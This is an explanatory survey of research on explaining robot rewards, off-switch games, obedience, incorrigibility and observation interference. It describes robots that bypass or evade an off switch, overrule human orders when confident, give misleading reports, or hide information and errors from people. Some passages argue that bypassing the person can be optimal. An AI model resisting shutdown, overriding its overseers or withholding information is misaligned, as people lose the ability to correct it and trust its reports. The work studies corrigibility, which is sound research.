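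### Describing the reward or showing the behaviour

Sanneman and Shah consider reward functions that are weighted sums of features, like those in the grid experiment. For a robot that carries coffee, the features might be spills, seconds and noise. *Feature-space* explanations describe the features and their weights. *Policy-space* explanations show the behaviour that the reward function produces.

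The simplest feature-space explanation is the whole list of weights. If the list is too long, the robot can give only the most important features, or use an *abstraction* that merges several of them, such as "mess" for spills, drips and crumbs. In policy space, the robot can demonstrate its best and worst paths, or summarize its behaviour by showing the moments when a wrong action would reduce the reward most. It can also split an action's expected reward into parts, such as the reward for speed and the reward for a dry floor.

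Each kind of explanation leaves something for the person to work out. If she reads that the robot loses 5 points for a spill and 0.1 for each second, she knows that it would spend up to 50 seconds to avoid a spill, but she may not be able to tell which route it will take. If she watches it move slowly across the kitchen, she sees the route but can't tell whether it is trying to avoid spills or noise. And if the reward is a neural network with no readable features, as in most deep reinforcement learning, the robot may have no list of feature weights to show her.

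Sanneman and Shah expected feature-space explanations to work better in simple domains and policy-space explanations in complex ones. They distinguished four sources of complexity: the number of features, how hard each feature is to interpret, the size and type of the environment, and the person's other tasks at the time. They expected a second task to reduce understanding without changing which type of explanation works better. Their planned domains ranged from a small grid to a spacecraft landing game and a route-planning task, which some people would do while monitoring a robot on rocky ground.

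One proposed way to measure people's understanding is to ask them to describe in their own words how the robot decides, pick its features from a list and weight them, predict which of several paths it would prefer, and demonstrate the best path themselves. The first two tasks test whether people know the reward's features, and the last two test whether they can work out what behaviour the reward favours.

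If the person's answer is a list or ranking, its score is the number of statements it shares with the robot's, divided by the number of different statements in the two combined. Suppose the robot gives the most weight to spills, then seconds, then noise, and the person swaps the last two. She gets two of the three pairwise comparisons right but scores 0.5, because the two rankings contain four different comparisons.

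For the demonstration, the 2021 proposal divided the reward that the person's path lost by the reward of the best path. This fails when rewards are negative. In the delivery game, where each move costs a point, a path worth −7 when the best is worth −5 would score 1.4, above a perfect score of 1. A later version fixes this by comparing the loss with the worst possible path:

$$BD = 1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^-)}$$

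Here ξ* is the best path, ξ^H the person's and ξ⁻ the worst. If the worst path is worth −10, hers now scores 0.6.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* compared a broad range of reward explanations in scenarios of varying complexity. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) report in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* that hand-made abstractions did well in that study at balancing how much people understood against how hard they had to work.

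More information can still be worth the effort. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Saliency maps highlighted what the agent attended to, and bars showed which types of reward it expected. Only the two together gave people a significantly better understanding than no explanation.

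### How much detail to give

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah looked for a way to generate abstractions automatically at any level of detail. They used the *information bottleneck*, a method that compresses data while keeping whatever helps to predict a chosen quantity. Here X is a situation's features, Y its reward and Z the group that the abstraction puts it in. The method looks for the grouping that maximizes

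$$I(Y;Z) - \lambda \, I(X;Z)$$

where I(Y;Z) is the number of bits that the group gives about the reward, and I(X;Z), the *complexity*, is the number of bits that it gives about the situation itself. A higher λ produces fewer and broader groups.

For example, take four squares worth 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. One explanation puts the two good squares in one group and the two bad ones in another, which takes one bit. Someone who knows only the groups would guess 0.75 for the good squares and −0.75 for the bad ones, with an average squared error, or *distortion*, of 0.0625. A second explanation pairs 1 with −1 and 0.5 with −0.5. It also takes one bit, but she would have to guess 0 for every square, so the distortion would be 0.625, ten times as high.

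The experiments used this difference to vary complexity and distortion separately. Participants saw a heat map of a five-by-five grid, divided into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares by reward, and others by something less relevant, such as their column. In one grid the reward fell off smoothly from the best square, and in the other it was random. Participants then ranked features by importance, drew the best path they could and answered six standard questions about mental workload.

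Fifty-one people completed the grid survey, and the researchers excluded six of them. The table gives the correlations for the rest.

| Grid | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |

Understanding fell as distortion rose, and workload tended to rise with complexity. A second survey of 47 people used rewards based on the amount of blue in a colour. The ranking scores and the workload again matched the theory's predictions, but the path scores didn't. Sanneman and colleagues suspect that the more complicated pictures were hard to use.

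The near-perfect correlation of −0.97 probably reflects the maps as much as the people, because nobody can rank two squares correctly from a map that merges them. The link between complexity and workload is more informative because it could easily have been absent, and in the smooth grid it was weak.

If the link holds, a designer could adjust λ to give a coarse map to someone who is busy and a fine one to someone with time to study it. But in these experiments the robot's reward was fixed, and the participants had no objective of their own to teach it. The experiments therefore show that people can read such a map, but they don't show whether it makes people better teachers.

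### Examples chosen to reveal an objective

A self-driving car that always prefers to merge behind other cars may brake suddenly and frighten a passenger who doesn't know about this preference. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), Huang, Held and colleagues tried to prepare passengers by showing them the car's behaviour beforehand. This reverses the usual roles in inverse reinforcement learning, because the robot knows θ and the person infers it from the robot's demonstrations.

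The program assumes that she updates her belief with each path she sees, by the same rule as the robot in an assistance game. It picks the driving situations that most increase her belief in the true θ. An empty road is a poor choice, because the car would drive straight on under almost every θ. A car in the next lane is better, because the robot must either speed up and cut in ahead of it or slow down and merge behind.

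The choice of examples depends on what the program assumes about her eyesight and judgement. A perfect observer would rule out every θ whose best path differed at all from the one she saw, and the program found a single example that let such an observer rule out every alternative. Real people can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also tried models of a less precise observer. In one, she rules out a θ only if it would have put the car visibly far from where she saw it. Other models measured the gap in reward or in strategy, or made each θ less likely instead of ruling it out.

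Participants watched the chosen examples, then picked the car's path from four options in each of six new situations and rated their confidence. Among 161 people, the model based on visible distance worked best, and it was significantly better than the single example chosen for a perfect observer (p = 0.025). But it wasn't significantly better than eight situations chosen at random (p = 0.23, with 28 more people in the random group).

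This seems to be because people overgeneralized. Those who had seen the car cut in ahead but never merge behind tended to assume that it always cut in, so they did worse on situations where it merged behind than people who had seen neither. The number of examples made almost no difference, but whether they covered both strategies made a large one. Huang and colleagues devised their measure of coverage after seeing these results, so they tested the idea on 53 new people. Adding examples of the missing strategies worked better than showing random situations, though only just (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

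Every example in the study showed the car's real behaviour, but the one-sided selections still misled people. In an assistance game, a person misled this way might waste effort correcting a fault that the robot doesn't have.

### One round of the scouting game

In the studies described so far, the system explains an objective it has finished learning. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses a game in which robots explain an objective while they are still learning it, so the explanation can affect what the person teaches next.

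A human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares. Their four goals are to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect resources. Only the commander sees how much each goal matters, as percentages that add up to 100, and the scouts begin by giving each goal 25 per cent.

Suppose her percentages strongly favour saving time. At the start of a round, the scouts look around and each proposes a path, one of which is a detour to collect gold. The scouts always propose the plan that is best under their current estimate, rather than the one whose acceptance or rejection would teach them the most. Yuan and colleagues reasoned that the most informative question is usually about a plan the scouts are unsure of, and that asking it would make them look unreliable and tell her little about their current estimate.

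The explanation comes next and depends on the experimental group. The commander then accepts or rejects each of the three proposals, so she has eight possible replies. She rejects the detour.

The scouts update their estimate in two steps. In the first, they take her reply literally, as a Boltzmann-rational choice between what the team can expect to achieve with the proposed path and without it. When she rejects the detour, they lower the weight on gold and raise the weight on whatever the team gains by skipping the detour.

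The second step treats her as a pedagogic person, who chooses the reply that will bring the scouts' estimate closest to her real values. The scouts compare her reply with the seven she didn't give. They can't measure the distance to her real values, so they use their newly updated estimate in place of those values. In effect, they move their estimate further in the direction that set her reply apart from the others.

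Finally, the scouts move. A scout whose proposal she accepted follows it as far as the terrain allows, and the others replan using the new estimate. The scouts can't keep proposing moves until she agrees, because she would then be controlling them directly.

### What the explanations changed

Yuan and colleagues compared three groups of 45 students. One group saw only the proposed paths. Another also saw a short reason, for example that a path was among the top 1 per cent for saving time. The third saw a full explanation, which also included the path's drawbacks for the other goals and how the scouts' estimate of the student's values was changing.

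| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the scouts' estimate and her real values | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| When her estimate of the scouts' values settled | No improvement | 75% of the way through | 50% of the way through |
| Average playing time (minutes) | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The measure of agreement is *Kendall's τ*, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if they match, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. Four goals make six pairs. If we ignore ties, a τ of 0.5 means the scouts put about 75 per cent of the pairs in the right order. With proposals only, the figure is 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent from guessing.

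Both kinds of explanation therefore helped the scouts learn, and the advantage appeared within the first quarter of the game. But even the best group's scouts still ranked about one pair of goals in four in the wrong order. Yuan and colleagues use "converged" to mean that the estimates stopped improving, not that they were right. Kendall's τ also doesn't measure the size of the percentages, so a scout could rank the goals perfectly and still misjudge how much gold is worth a minute's delay.

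The full explanation gave the commander a significantly better idea of what the scouts believed, perhaps partly because it showed her how their estimate was changing. But it took ten minutes longer than the brief one, and the scouts learned no more from her. Yuan and colleagues suggest that she may have had no attention left for the extra detail, or that with only eight possible replies she could find the best one without it. If the second reason is right, full explanations would be more useful in a game where she could say more.

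People who saw only the scouts' proposals learned nothing measurable about the scouts' values over about 15 rounds. This is a problem for any model that assumes a person can infer the robot's belief from its actions.

The explanations gave reasons for the scouts' plan, such as saving time, but not for the belief behind it. A commander who learned that the scouts valued gold wouldn't know which of her earlier replies had led them to. As Yuan and colleagues describe them, the explanations also didn't tell her how the scouts would interpret a rejection. All three groups played with the same learning algorithm, so the experiment can't show whether the algorithm's second, pedagogic step helped.

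After excluding people who failed attention checks, Yuan and colleagues had 148 participants. They then removed 13 as statistical outliers, leaving equal groups of 45. Removing outliers can make results look more consistent than they are, but the differences in the scouts' learning are large enough (p < 0.001) that the removal probably doesn't account for them.

### When an explanation changes the answer

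A robot's explanation might bring the robot and a person into agreement by changing what she says rather than what the robot believes. If the robot tells her that a detour is excellent for collecting gold, she may accept the detour because the reason sounds good, even though she cares more about time. The robot then counts her acceptance as evidence that she wanted the gold.

There is good evidence that what people see beside their options affects their answers. In experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, showing people a score next to each path made their choices agree more with the scores. Those scores came from the true reward function, but a robot that showed scores from its own estimate could bias people towards its mistakes in the same way, and then treat their answers as evidence that its estimate was right.

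The scouting game offers some evidence against this worry. The researchers had assigned the commander's values, so they could check the scouts' estimate against them. If the explanations had mainly led people to accept whatever the scouts proposed, the estimate should have become less accurate, but it became more accurate. The explanations also didn't increase people's trust in the scouts.

But this was an easy case, because the commander had her values in front of her as percentages and could compare every proposal with them. Someone deciding how much she cares about her own time has no such list, so a confident explanation may influence her more.

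Another reason for caution is that the system adapted its explanations to the commander's satisfaction ratings, which she gave after every round. A commander may be more satisfied with an explanation that makes a bad plan sound reasonable than with one that reveals the scouts' mistake, so a system that optimized her ratings more strongly could learn to give her the first kind. The adaptation seems harmless if it only leads to shorter sentences.

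One partial remedy is for the robot to treat agreement as weaker evidence when the person is likely to agree anyway. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, built a model of this for a robot that gives recommendations. A person searches a series of sites for threats, and at each one the robot recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first. This protects her but takes time. With probability t, her level of trust, she simply follows the advice. Otherwise she makes up her own mind, and p is the probability that she then chooses the recommended action:

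$$P(\text{accept}) = t + (1 - t)\,p, \qquad P(\text{reject}) = (1 - t)(1 - p)$$

Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to put safety or speed first, and it recommends the armoured robot. If she decided for herself, she would use the armoured robot 90 per cent of the time if she puts safety first, and 10 per cent of the time if she puts speed first. If t is 0.8, those figures rise to 98 and 82 per cent. Her acceptance therefore raises the probability the robot assigns to her putting safety first only from 0.5 to 0.54. If she rejects the recommendation, that probability falls to 0.1, as it would with no trust, because trust makes both kinds of people less likely to reject by the same factor.

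A robot that ignores the person's trust in it can become almost certain of the wrong objective. Suppose she really puts speed first and accepts eight of ten such recommendations, about as many as the model predicts. A robot that reads every acceptance as her own choice ends up with odds of more than 500,000 to 1 that she puts safety first, while one that allows for her trust gives that a probability of about 5 per cent.

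The same correction could apply to explanations, with t as the chance that she accepts a proposal because the explanation persuaded her. The robot would need a reasonable estimate of t. Bhat and colleagues' robot estimates its model of trust from the ratings that people give as they work, but persuasion may be harder to report than trust, since people often don't notice what persuaded them. In their study with real people, when the robot started with a poor idea of what each person wanted, it earned more trust if it adapted to that person's values in this way. That is encouraging for the learning method, but the trust it earns also makes later agreement less informative.

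### A driving test for values

A person could also check the robot without relying on its explanation, as an examiner does when she gives a learner a driving test instead of asking whether he drives well. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, work out how short such a test can be. They call a robot's policy π′ *ε-value aligned* with a person's reward R if, from every state s,

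$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi'}(s) \leq \epsilon$$

where the first term is the most reward that she could get from that state and the second is what she would get with the robot in charge. If ε is 0, the robot must act perfectly by her standards. Its reward function doesn't have to equal hers, as long as everything it might consider best is also best for her.

The test builds on the inequalities from Brown and Niekum's work on teaching robots, but uses them to check what a robot has already learned. For this purpose the inequalities must be strict, meaning that the robot's weights must make each good action better than the worse one, not just equally good. A robot whose weights were all zero would consider every policy equally good, so it would pass a test that allowed ties and might then do anything.

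Many of the inequalities are redundant, and removing them can make the test very short. In one grid world, the person values reaching a green square at 50, each white square at -1, and each square of blue water at -50. Two questions are enough to check any robot there. It has to prefer finishing at the green square to wandering over more white squares, and prefer white squares to water. Passing guarantees good behaviour in this grid world, but one with a different layout may need different questions.

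A person who can't write down her reward function can still produce a test for robots by comparing paths, as in preference learning. A program infers her weights from her answers and keeps only the comparisons necessary for the test. In a driving simulation with an artificial person, one test needed only six of her 100 comparisons and classified every robot correctly. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72 per cent.

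Such a test could also reveal persuasion. If the person makes her comparisons before the robot explains anything, its explanations can't have influenced them. If the robot agrees with her later answers but fails the test on her earlier ones, it has either changed her mind or misread her, and she can look into which.

The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The robot must act rationally on a reward that is a weighted sum of features the person shares, and its answers must reflect the reward it acts on. If she can only ask what it would do in particular situations, no number of questions can prove that its values match hers exactly, because it may choose differently the next time it faces the same situation.

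## Deferring to the person in the off-switch game

A person who can't be sure what a robot has learned will want to be able to switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would allow this. Even without a survival instinct, a robot with almost any goal, such as fetching coffee, has some reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. They argue that the robot will accept being switched off if it is unsure what the person wants and treats her decision to press the switch as evidence about that.

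Suppose the robot is about to clear out the fridge. The plan is worth U to the person, where U is positive if she wants the old food gone and negative if she was saving it for dinner. She knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the switch, and both players receive U.
- It can switch itself off, and both receive 0.
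- It can announce the plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

### Why waiting is at least as good

A rational person lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so waiting earns the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, that is at least as much as the robot would earn by acting, and at least as much as it would earn by switching itself off. The same must therefore hold on average:

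$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best that the robot can do without her.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to U being +10 and 0.4 to U being −10. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the plan whenever it would do harm. The difference of 4 is the expected loss the person prevents.

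Waiting helps only because her choice depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time instead, waiting would earn an expected 0.5 × 2 = 1, less than the 2 it would expect from acting. So the robot has a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from her.

If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is strictly better as long as the robot gives at least some probability, however small, to each of two possibilities, that the plan is good and that it is bad.

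### A person who makes mistakes

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \cdot (1 - \varepsilon) \cdot 10 - 0.4 \cdot \varepsilon \cdot 10 = 6 - 10\varepsilon$$

This is more than 2, the value of acting, only when ε is below 0.4, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. More generally, if the robot thinks the plan is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10ε, so waiting is better when ε is less than 1 − p. When the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the robot defers to her over a plan it favours only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

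A robot may defer even to an error-prone person when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Suppose it believes a plan is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01. Acting is worth 4.9, and waiting is worth 9.9 − 14.9ε, where ε is the probability that the person makes the wrong choice. The robot will therefore defer if the person is wrong up to a third of the time, but only because its belief includes the small chance of losing 500.

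A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the person and will bypass the switch if it thinks there is any chance she will make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this can be the right behaviour. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

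To analyse less extreme cases, they assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 \, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \, P(\text{correction})$$

The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person's corrections were random. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain, and when the person becomes more likely to approve a plan as its value rises. Waiting is worthwhile if the first term is greater than the second.

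In their calculations, the person follows the Boltzmann formula. With β = 1, she would make the wrong choice about the fridge about once in 22,000 times. For her to be wrong 40 per cent of the time, β would have to be about 0.04. The formula therefore makes her look most reliable when the decision matters most, which the toddler example contradicts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes both the normal distribution and the Boltzmann formula as typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that this choice depends on only five statistics.

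### Obedience and performance

The off-switch game has one plan and one decision. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives an order at every step, learns from it, and then either follows it or does something else. They call the probability that the robot follows the order its *obedience*. Its *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it earns on average compared with a robot that follows every order.

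The half-asleep coffee drinker from the first section shows how the two conflict. She prefers coffee, which is worth 1 to her, but orders it on only 73 per cent of mornings, so an obedient robot averages 0.73 a day. A robot that has learned this preference can score 1 a day by always bringing coffee. Its autonomy advantage is 0.27, but it overrules her on 27 per cent of mornings.

Milli and colleagues analyse repeated games in which one step doesn't affect the next. They prove that if the robot's models are right, acting on the mean of its belief about the person's objective is never worse on average than obeying her. Such a robot is fully obedient only if the person is rational. As it learns her objective, it gets closer to following only the orders that are best for her. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots eventually gained more by overruling people who made more mistakes,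 but they took longer to learn from those people's orders.

This confidence makes the robot perform worse if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose the coffee drinker comes to prefer tea after 100 mornings, but the robot assumes that her objective is fixed. It has seen about 73 orders for coffee and 27 for tea, so it will take about another 100 mornings for her new orders to balance the old ones. Until then it will bring coffee even when she asks for tea. An obedient robot would be right 73 per cent of the time from the first morning after the change.

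Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with the wrong set of features. Robots that were missing some of the features the person cared about obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually reached the maximum advantage. A robot will never follow an order if no θ in its set would make that order the best one, and extra features give it more ways to explain the person's orders. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

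They also found that a robot that acts on its full belief is more sensitive to a wrong β than a simpler learner, which ignores the prior and picks the θ that makes her orders most likely. In their model, a wrong β only changes the scale of the simpler learner's estimate, so it doesn't change what the robot does. With the full belief, β determines how much weight the robot gives her orders relative to the prior, so an error in β can change its actions.

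The simpler learner also lets the robot check whether it is missing features. A robot using this learner will follow the person's first order if some θ would make that order the best one. The robot can therefore obey for ten steps and calculate how many of those orders it would have followed if each had been the first. If it would not have followed nearly all of them, it is probably missing features and should go on obeying. In simulations, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

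### Errors that the robot doesn't know about

The check doesn't catch every error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats them as the same action. It might not distinguish fresh coffee from stale, for instance. The robot predicts her choices perfectly, so it passes the check, stops obeying and serves the stale coffee every time.

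Carey also shows how a programmer's mistake in the reward function can make a robot ignore its off switch. His robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one game out of ten, the programmer gets a sign wrong, and the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead.

The faulty robot knows the right probabilities for θ and learns from the person's orders, but nothing she can tell it about θ will help, because its formula values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1. Five per cent of games combine the wrong sign with θ = 1, and she loses 50 points in each of them, which averages 2.5 points per game over all games. The most she can gain from the other games is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.45 points per game, so she expects to lose at least 1.05 points per game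 whatever she does.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot can ignore it, because the faulty robot sees no reason to stop. Carey then considers a robot that must shut down when told to. The person can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it does something else. This strategy earns 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.

However, if the faulty robot can avoid the situations where the switch works, it will, and the game becomes a loss again. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot useless, because it switches itself off even when nothing is wrong. The designer could instead set the reward to exactly what the robot would have received by carrying on. But then even the smallest benefit from avoiding the switch, such as being able to use its parts for something else, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

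Carey says that only trivial changes are needed to produce the same failures with a wrong prior. In the fridge game, suppose the plan is good with probability 0.6, but the robot's prior is 0.99, and the person makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time. The robot estimates that she is five times as likely to be wrong as it is, so it acts and earns 2 on average, whereas waiting would have earned 5.5. It fails to defer because it does so only when its own model implies that it might be wrong, and here the model itself contains the error.

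Carey concludes that the switch should depend on as few assumptions as possible. He suggests combining a small shutdown module that engineers could check separately with a robot that has a slight incentive to keep the module working, even if the rest of its program is wrong. He thinks it should be feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game.

### The problem of fully updated deference

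Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that uncertainty gives a robot only a temporary reason to defer. If the robot defers because the person knows something about the objective that it doesn't, it can do better than deferring by learning what she knows. Once it has learned everything it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. He calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as MIRI's response to CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley.

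In the fridge game, the robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident that the plan is good. The table shows the advantage of waiting over acting at different levels of confidence.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Person never wrong | Person wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 1.00 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

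If the person never makes mistakes, the advantage of deferring to her falls to zero but never becomes negative. But this assumes that there is no penalty for asking her. If interrupting her carries a penalty of 0.2 points, a robot that is 99 per cent confident will bypass her.

An uncertain robot may also find another way to learn about U. If it could disable the switch and lose 1 point to look through her shopping lists, it would learn U exactly. That would be worth 6 − 1 = 5 to a robot that starts at 0.6, while waiting is worth 6 − 10ε. The robot therefore prefers the shopping lists if her error rate, ε, is above 10 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model, in which the person's decision at the switch is the robot's only source of information.

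Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but isn't sure which colour that is. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask people about colours but not to stop making paperclips, because every objective it considers possible involves them.

One reply is to give the robot a wider prior that covers many more objectives, including ones with no paperclips. Milli and colleagues' results with extra features give this some support. But it still works only if the prior includes the true objective and the human model is good enough for the evidence to lead the robot there. Carey argues that reasoning about everything that could matter is intractable, so designers will have to use shortcuts, and the robot may not doubt them.

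Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justified made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many possible actions. A robot with no idea what the customer likes can't pick a sensible plan to propose. A wide prior makes the robot less likely to become sure of the wrong thing, but it doesn't make deference permanent, because a robot that learns correctly will still become confident eventually.

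The other reply is that deference does fade, but this is not a problem because an agent that has learned correctly needs less correction. If the robot really is 99 per cent likely to be right about the fridge and the person makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time, overruling her gains her 0.4 points on average. This reply depends on nearly all the assumptions from the first section. The prior must be right and include the true objective, the human model must be accurate, and her objective must not have changed since the robot learned it.

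If those assumptions hold, the reply seems correct. The person loses nothing, by the model's measure, when a robot stops deferring because it knows what she wants. But a robot that is wrongly certain also bypasses the switch, so she can't tell from this behavior which kind she has. People want an off switch mainly for cases where the design has gone wrong, and the second reply assumes that it hasn't. Fully updated deference is therefore dangerous mostly in combination with the errors Carey describes, and his separate shutdown module addresses those errors more directly than either reply.

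### When the assistant knows things that the person doesn't

In all of these games, the person can tell whether a plan is good for her. But someone can know exactly what she wants without knowing what a plan will do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player see only part of the situation. The players still share the same payoff, and the person is perfectly rational.

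In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job. Only the assistant can tell whether it is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. If the code doesn't run, the payoff is 0. If it does, the payoffs are as follows:

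| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for her decision. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. Over the four cases, the average is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only if the code is modern. She makes the same decisions as before, and the average rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even when the assistant completely shares her goals and she makes no mistakes, it does better by bypassing her half the time. This cannot happen in the original off-switch game.

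Garber and colleagues prove that if one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can safely make all the decisions. In the original game, that player is the person. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, neither can safely make all the decisions.

It seems natural to expect that a better-informed person would get more deference, but Garber and colleagues find that this isn't always true. They extend the example to three versions of the operating system:

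| Her system | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait, and she should run the code only on version 2.0. This earns 1 on average. If she sees the whole number, the assistant should run type A without asking and wait only with type B. Her extra knowledge lets her reject type B on version 1.0 and accept it on version 1.1, so the average rises to 4/3, even though running type A without asking sometimes loses 2 points. If the assistant always waited, she wouldn't know which type she was approving, and the average would be only 7/6.

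Under the best policies, the assistant's choice to wait is also a signal to the person. In the two-version game, it lets her infer that the code is modern, though she would make the same decisions if she missed the signal. In other games she may need to understand it, and a person who ignores it can even do worse when she knows more. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* discusses a related problem, in which the robot fails to understand the person's signals.

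### Reporting the facts

The file problem has a simpler solution, in which the assistant tells the person which type of code it has. She then runs legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, and the assistant can wait every time. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2, the highest possible. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can report everything it sees, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always defers. If the person does all the reporting instead, the assistant never needs to defer.

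However, an assistant that can report only part of what it sees may defer less than one that can't report anything. In one family of examples, adding a single possible message changes the assistant from always deferring to almost never deferring. The pair's payoff never falls when it can communicate more, but a designer who adds a few standard alerts to make an assistant more deferential could get the opposite result.

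Deference therefore requires the assistant to ask about values, since only the person knows how much a crash matters to her, and to report facts, since only the assistant knows whether the code will cause one. If it asks "Shall I run this?" without describing the code, she has the final decision but lacks the information to make it well.

She also has to be able to trust the reports. Suppose she follows the reports about the code, but some mislead her, perhaps because she misunderstands them. She earns 2 on average when she follows a correct report and −1.5 when she follows a misleading one. If more than about 7 per cent are misleading, she would earn more by letting the assistant run legacy code without asking.

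Dishonest reports are worse. An assistant whose only objective is to get its code run, and which has found out which version she has, would tell her each time that the code is the right type for her system and then wait for her decision. She would approve every time, so the assistant would control the outcome even though she made the final decision. She would earn 0.5 on average, half as much as if the assistant told her nothing.

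### When an assistant gains by hiding things

Because the assistant and the person share a reward, the assistant has no reason to deceive her for its own benefit, but it may still have reasons to limit what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines *observation interference* as choosing an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effects.

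In their model, the best assistant sometimes reveals information rather than hiding it. In one example, an assistant tries to install software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, her best choice is to skip the experiment and earn 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, whereas training on ratings from evaluators who see only part of what happened can teach a system to hide them.

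Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons for interference. One is that the assistant knows something it has no other way to tell the person. Suppose she is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the rest of her system. If it can only change the list, it should remove the versions that won't work. The shorter list contains less information but helps her choose better.

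An assistant may also change how a person's options appear to her so that it can learn preferences her real options wouldn't reveal. If she is choosing between two similar computers, her choice doesn't show whether she would prefer a very different kind, so the assistant may make one of them look like that kind and see which she picks. The researchers call this interference rather than deception, but a user who didn't know about the practice would probably disagree.

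The last reason is that more information can make an error-prone person choose worse. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. From a manual, she learns which setting is better and by how much, while from a short summary she learns only which is better. If she follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she earns about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she makes more mistakes when she knows the difference is only 1 point.

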